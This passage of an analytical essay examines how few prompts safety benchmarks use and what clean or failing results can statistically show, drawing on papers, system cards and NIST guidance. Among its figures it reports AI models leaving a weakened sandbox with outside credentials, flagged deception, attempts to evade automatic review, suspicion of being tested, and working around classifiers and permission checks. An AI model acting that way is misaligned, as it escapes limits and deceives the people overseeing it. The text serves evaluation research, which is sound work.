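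Bounds based on the total number of questions are also too tight for the worst category. The SafetyBench subset has 300 questions in each of seven categories, so a result with no errors would bound the error rate in each category at 0.99%, rather than the 0.14% for the whole subset. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were spread evenly over 12 categories, each would have about 43, and the bound for each category would be 6.7%.

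Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate fell from 1% in an older model to 0.5% in a newer one, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, they would have a 22.6% chance of detecting it. Half of the suites are large enough to detect a halving only if the older model fails at least about 8% of the time.

### Where a clean result stops being informative

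Kaur's boundary comes from the likelihood ratio in the first section. If an unsafe model fails at rate p and an acceptable one at rate rp, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n. Suppose the result has to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, and testers can afford at most N independent prompts. They can then get useful evidence only if p is above

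p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With N = 100,000, r = 1/2 and τ = 1/2, this gives the 0.0014% mentioned earlier.

Kaur derives τ from how bad it is to release an unsafe model compared with delaying an acceptable one. If the first mistake is L times as bad as the second, release makes sense once the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1/L, so τ is 1/(L × prior odds). For L = 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 915 clean prompts. Ruling out 0.1% takes 9,204, and ruling out 0.01% takes 92,097.

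The boundary depends on judgements about N, τ and r, although Kaur presents it as purely a matter of calculation. The calculation itself is sound. Raising the rate at which an acceptable model may fail from 50% to 90% of an unsafe model's rate makes the boundary five times as high. Kaur also often describes p as the category's harm rate, but nobody knows that rate before the test, so it is safer to read p as the rate the test has to rule out.

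The paper compares how much a clean result and a single failure each change the odds that the model is unsafe. The table gives both effects for 520 prompts and r = 1/2.

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Effect of no failures | Effect of one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 13.7 times lower | 6.8 times lower |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times lower | 1.8 times lower |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times higher |
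| 0.01% | 1.03 times lower | 1.95 times higher |

Kaur correctly concludes that above a rate of about 0.13% a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. But above about 0.27% even one failure favours the acceptable model, because an unsafe model would usually have failed more than once. A clean result therefore outweighs evidence of danger only between these two rates. Below 0.13%, one failure is the stronger evidence, and if testers can reproduce it, it also proves that the model is capable of the harm, which no number of clean results can refute.

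### What developers' figures support

Kaur also reviewed nine disclosures by AI developers, the newest from May 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the disclosures included the correlation between related prompts.

Reichherzer and colleagues collect three later, more specialised results on rare failures that do allow a calculation. In OpenAI's test of o1 on 100,000 synthetic prompts, a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses. A 2025 study of training against scheming found no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 runs. OpenAI reported that 0.0% of GPT-6 Astra samples contained an attempt to get around an automatic review.

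Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Result | Failures | 95% upper bound, if the trials are independent |
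| --- | --- | --- |
| o1, flagged for deception | about 170 in 100,000 | 0.19% |
| o4-mini version, misgrading | 0 in 2,800 | 0.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, leaving the sandbox | about 56 in 1,800 | 3.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, avoiding review | 0.0% of samples | depends on the number of samples |

An observed failure rate of 0.0% would give an upper bound of 3% on the true rate if it came from 100 samples, and 0.03% if it came from 10,000. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

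Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, which is strong evidence of improvement. The result does not show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Claude Opus 5.5, which left in 3.3%, because the difference is about four scenarios. The 3.1% rate is also not an estimate for ordinary use, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2's outputs more often included suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

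Comparative statements provide even less evidence about rare harms. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Without a rate for at least one of the models, readers cannot derive an upper bound for either from this comparison. Outsiders often cannot measure the missing rates themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks or on configurations that Anthropic's public interface does not offer. It adds that similar practices are common across the industry.

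### How much categories differ

An average can hide a very weak category, even in a recent model. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, a failure rate of 2.16%. Its worst category was illegal and controlled substances, which was new to that card. The model failed on more than 25% of those requests, more than eleven times its average rate. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on less than 5% of requests in the same category.

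The upper bound for that category depends on its size. If the model failed on exactly 25% of the prompts, the bound would be about 33% with 100 prompts and 27% with 1,000. At a 25% failure rate, even 20 prompts would have produced at least one failure 99.7% of the time. Detecting the problem required a category for drugs, which earlier cards did not have.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences across 121 models and 215 categories, including harm topics, attack types and programming languages. On jailbreak tests, the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 47 points out of 100. On WildGuard, a test of harmful requests, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others.

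Part of any such gap is chance. If a model's true score is 90 in each of five categories with 50 prompts each, its best and worst observed scores will still differ by about 10 points on average. A gap of 47 points is far too large to be chance unless the categories are tiny. The evidence for real differences between categories is weaker in the ordinary safety tests, where the standard deviation between categories averaged 5.6 points, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points in the example. Deniz and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to one style of jailbreak is almost no help in predicting its resistance to another. That seems right, and it is a reason not to estimate a missing category's score from those of similar categories.

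### What repeated sampling adds

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four older or smaller models on five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH benchmark. A shallow test used three responses to each prompt, and a deep test used 100. In the deep test, every model failed at least once on more prompts, and failures appeared in many more categories.

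A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three responses and a 37% chance of producing none in 100. Testing each prompt only a few times gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but it cannot distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails occasionally.

Collecting more responses to each prompt does not make up for having too few prompts. If testers find no failures in a category with five prompts, the upper bound on that category's failure rate is 45%, whether they collect three responses to each prompt or 100.

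The definition of failure mattered as much as the depth. When only harmful responses count, Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about four. The ratio rises to eleven if complying with a request also counts as a failure, even when the response is not labelled harmful. It falls to 2.5 if incoherent text counts too, because 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses were gibberish, which accounts for most of its 7.8% failure rate under that definition.

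Failure rates can also depend on temperature, which controls the randomness of responses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper on the same method, reports that one model's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 7.6% as the temperature went from 0 to 1. In the longer paper, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3% between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. A bound measured at one temperature therefore may not hold at another.

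### What official guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

In NIST AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of evaluations, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and state whether a score measures benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. They add that no single formula suits every evaluation.

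The report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. They can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of language models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one on data tables and one on logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on individual table questions, but their performance varied more between table questions. Applied to harm rates, the same analysis would help distinguish the first section's models A and B.

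NIST demonstrated the method on 22 models and three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, where wrong answers are common. In a harm category with no failures, a mixed model has the risks described earlier for hierarchical models.

Kaur's proposed reporting template is more specific to safety. It has 22 fields for each harm category, including the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation between related prompts and the success rate of the test procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says developers already hold the necessary data, but it is doubtful that they have this success rate. Readers could still compute a bound from just three numbers per category: the number of independent prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the number of prompts with a failure.

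### Are the tests too small to matter?

Kaur wrote partly to rebut critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. The critics are right that a few hundred prompts cannot establish that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1%, or reliably show that it has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not make AdvBench representative of real requests either.

Still, the controlled-substances result shows that ordinary tests are good for finding common failures quickly and for detecting when a new model is much worse in some category than the last one. A few hundred prompts per category are enough for both. Kaur holds that each result supports a limited claim that anyone can calculate. This position fits the evidence better than dismissing the tests, provided that the claim specifies the prompts it covers.

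Computing costs do not explain why the suites are so small. A shortage of independent, realistic prompts and accurate labels is a more likely reason. Broadwater's tests used about 1,400 input tokens and 400 output tokens for each response, including those used by the judge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test of 35,940 prompts, enough for a 0.1% limit in each of 12 categories, would cost about $1,000, and Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts would cost about $2,700. Long chains of reasoning could multiply these amounts, but a large developer could easily pay them.

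### Evidence beyond failure counts

In Kaur's template, developers state that clean results cannot certify a category below the boundary, and they name the evidence they rely on instead.

Capability tests are the strongest substitute where they apply. If a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, no prompt can extract it, even one written by an adversary. Anthropic can use this argument only in part, because it judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

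Developers need to set a threshold beforehand to judge a model's risk from evaluation results. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams produce biological research reports with the model's help, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the model is below the higher biological threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it.

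Where the capability exists, developers add safeguards. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse. Layers can make a rare failure measurable, because

chance of harm = chance that the model complies × chance that the classifier misses the response.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, so it complied with at most 8.5%. Suppose a model complies with 8.5% of the requests in a category, and the whole system, including its classifier, should give harmful responses to at most 0.01% of them. Testing the system directly takes 29,956 prompts without a failure. Alternatively, testers could bound the model and the classifier separately, giving each bound half of the 5% error allowance. Showing that the model complies at most 10% of the time takes about 1,600 requests, and showing that the classifier misses at most 0.1%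 of harmful responses takes 3,688 harmful responses without a miss. Multiplying the two bounds gives the 0.01% target.

The saving depends on where the 3,688 harmful responses come from. Collecting them from the tested model would take about 43,000 requests, more than the direct test needs. A "helpful-only" version of the model, which Anthropic describes as having no safeguards, could produce them quickly. The testers must then assume that the classifier catches the same share of harmful responses from both models. A jailbreak that disguises the response could make that assumption false by defeating both layers at once.

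Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrealistic prompts. NIST's *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026) describes it as a growing need alongside testing before release. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure counts only detected cases, so bounding the actual rate also requires an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses. Monitoring works best for harms that people can stop or reverse once they notice them.

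Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines these kinds of evidence in an argument about misaligned models. Its eight main claims cover hidden capabilities, known and unknown misalignment, and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The claims have grades such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" instead of an ε and a δ, so nobody can calculate how often arguments of this kind would approve an unsafe model. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Kaur suggests working out how far each kind of evidence can move the odds, as the clean-result formula does for benchmarks. Kaur has done this only for tests that count failures, and leaves open how to combine the results.
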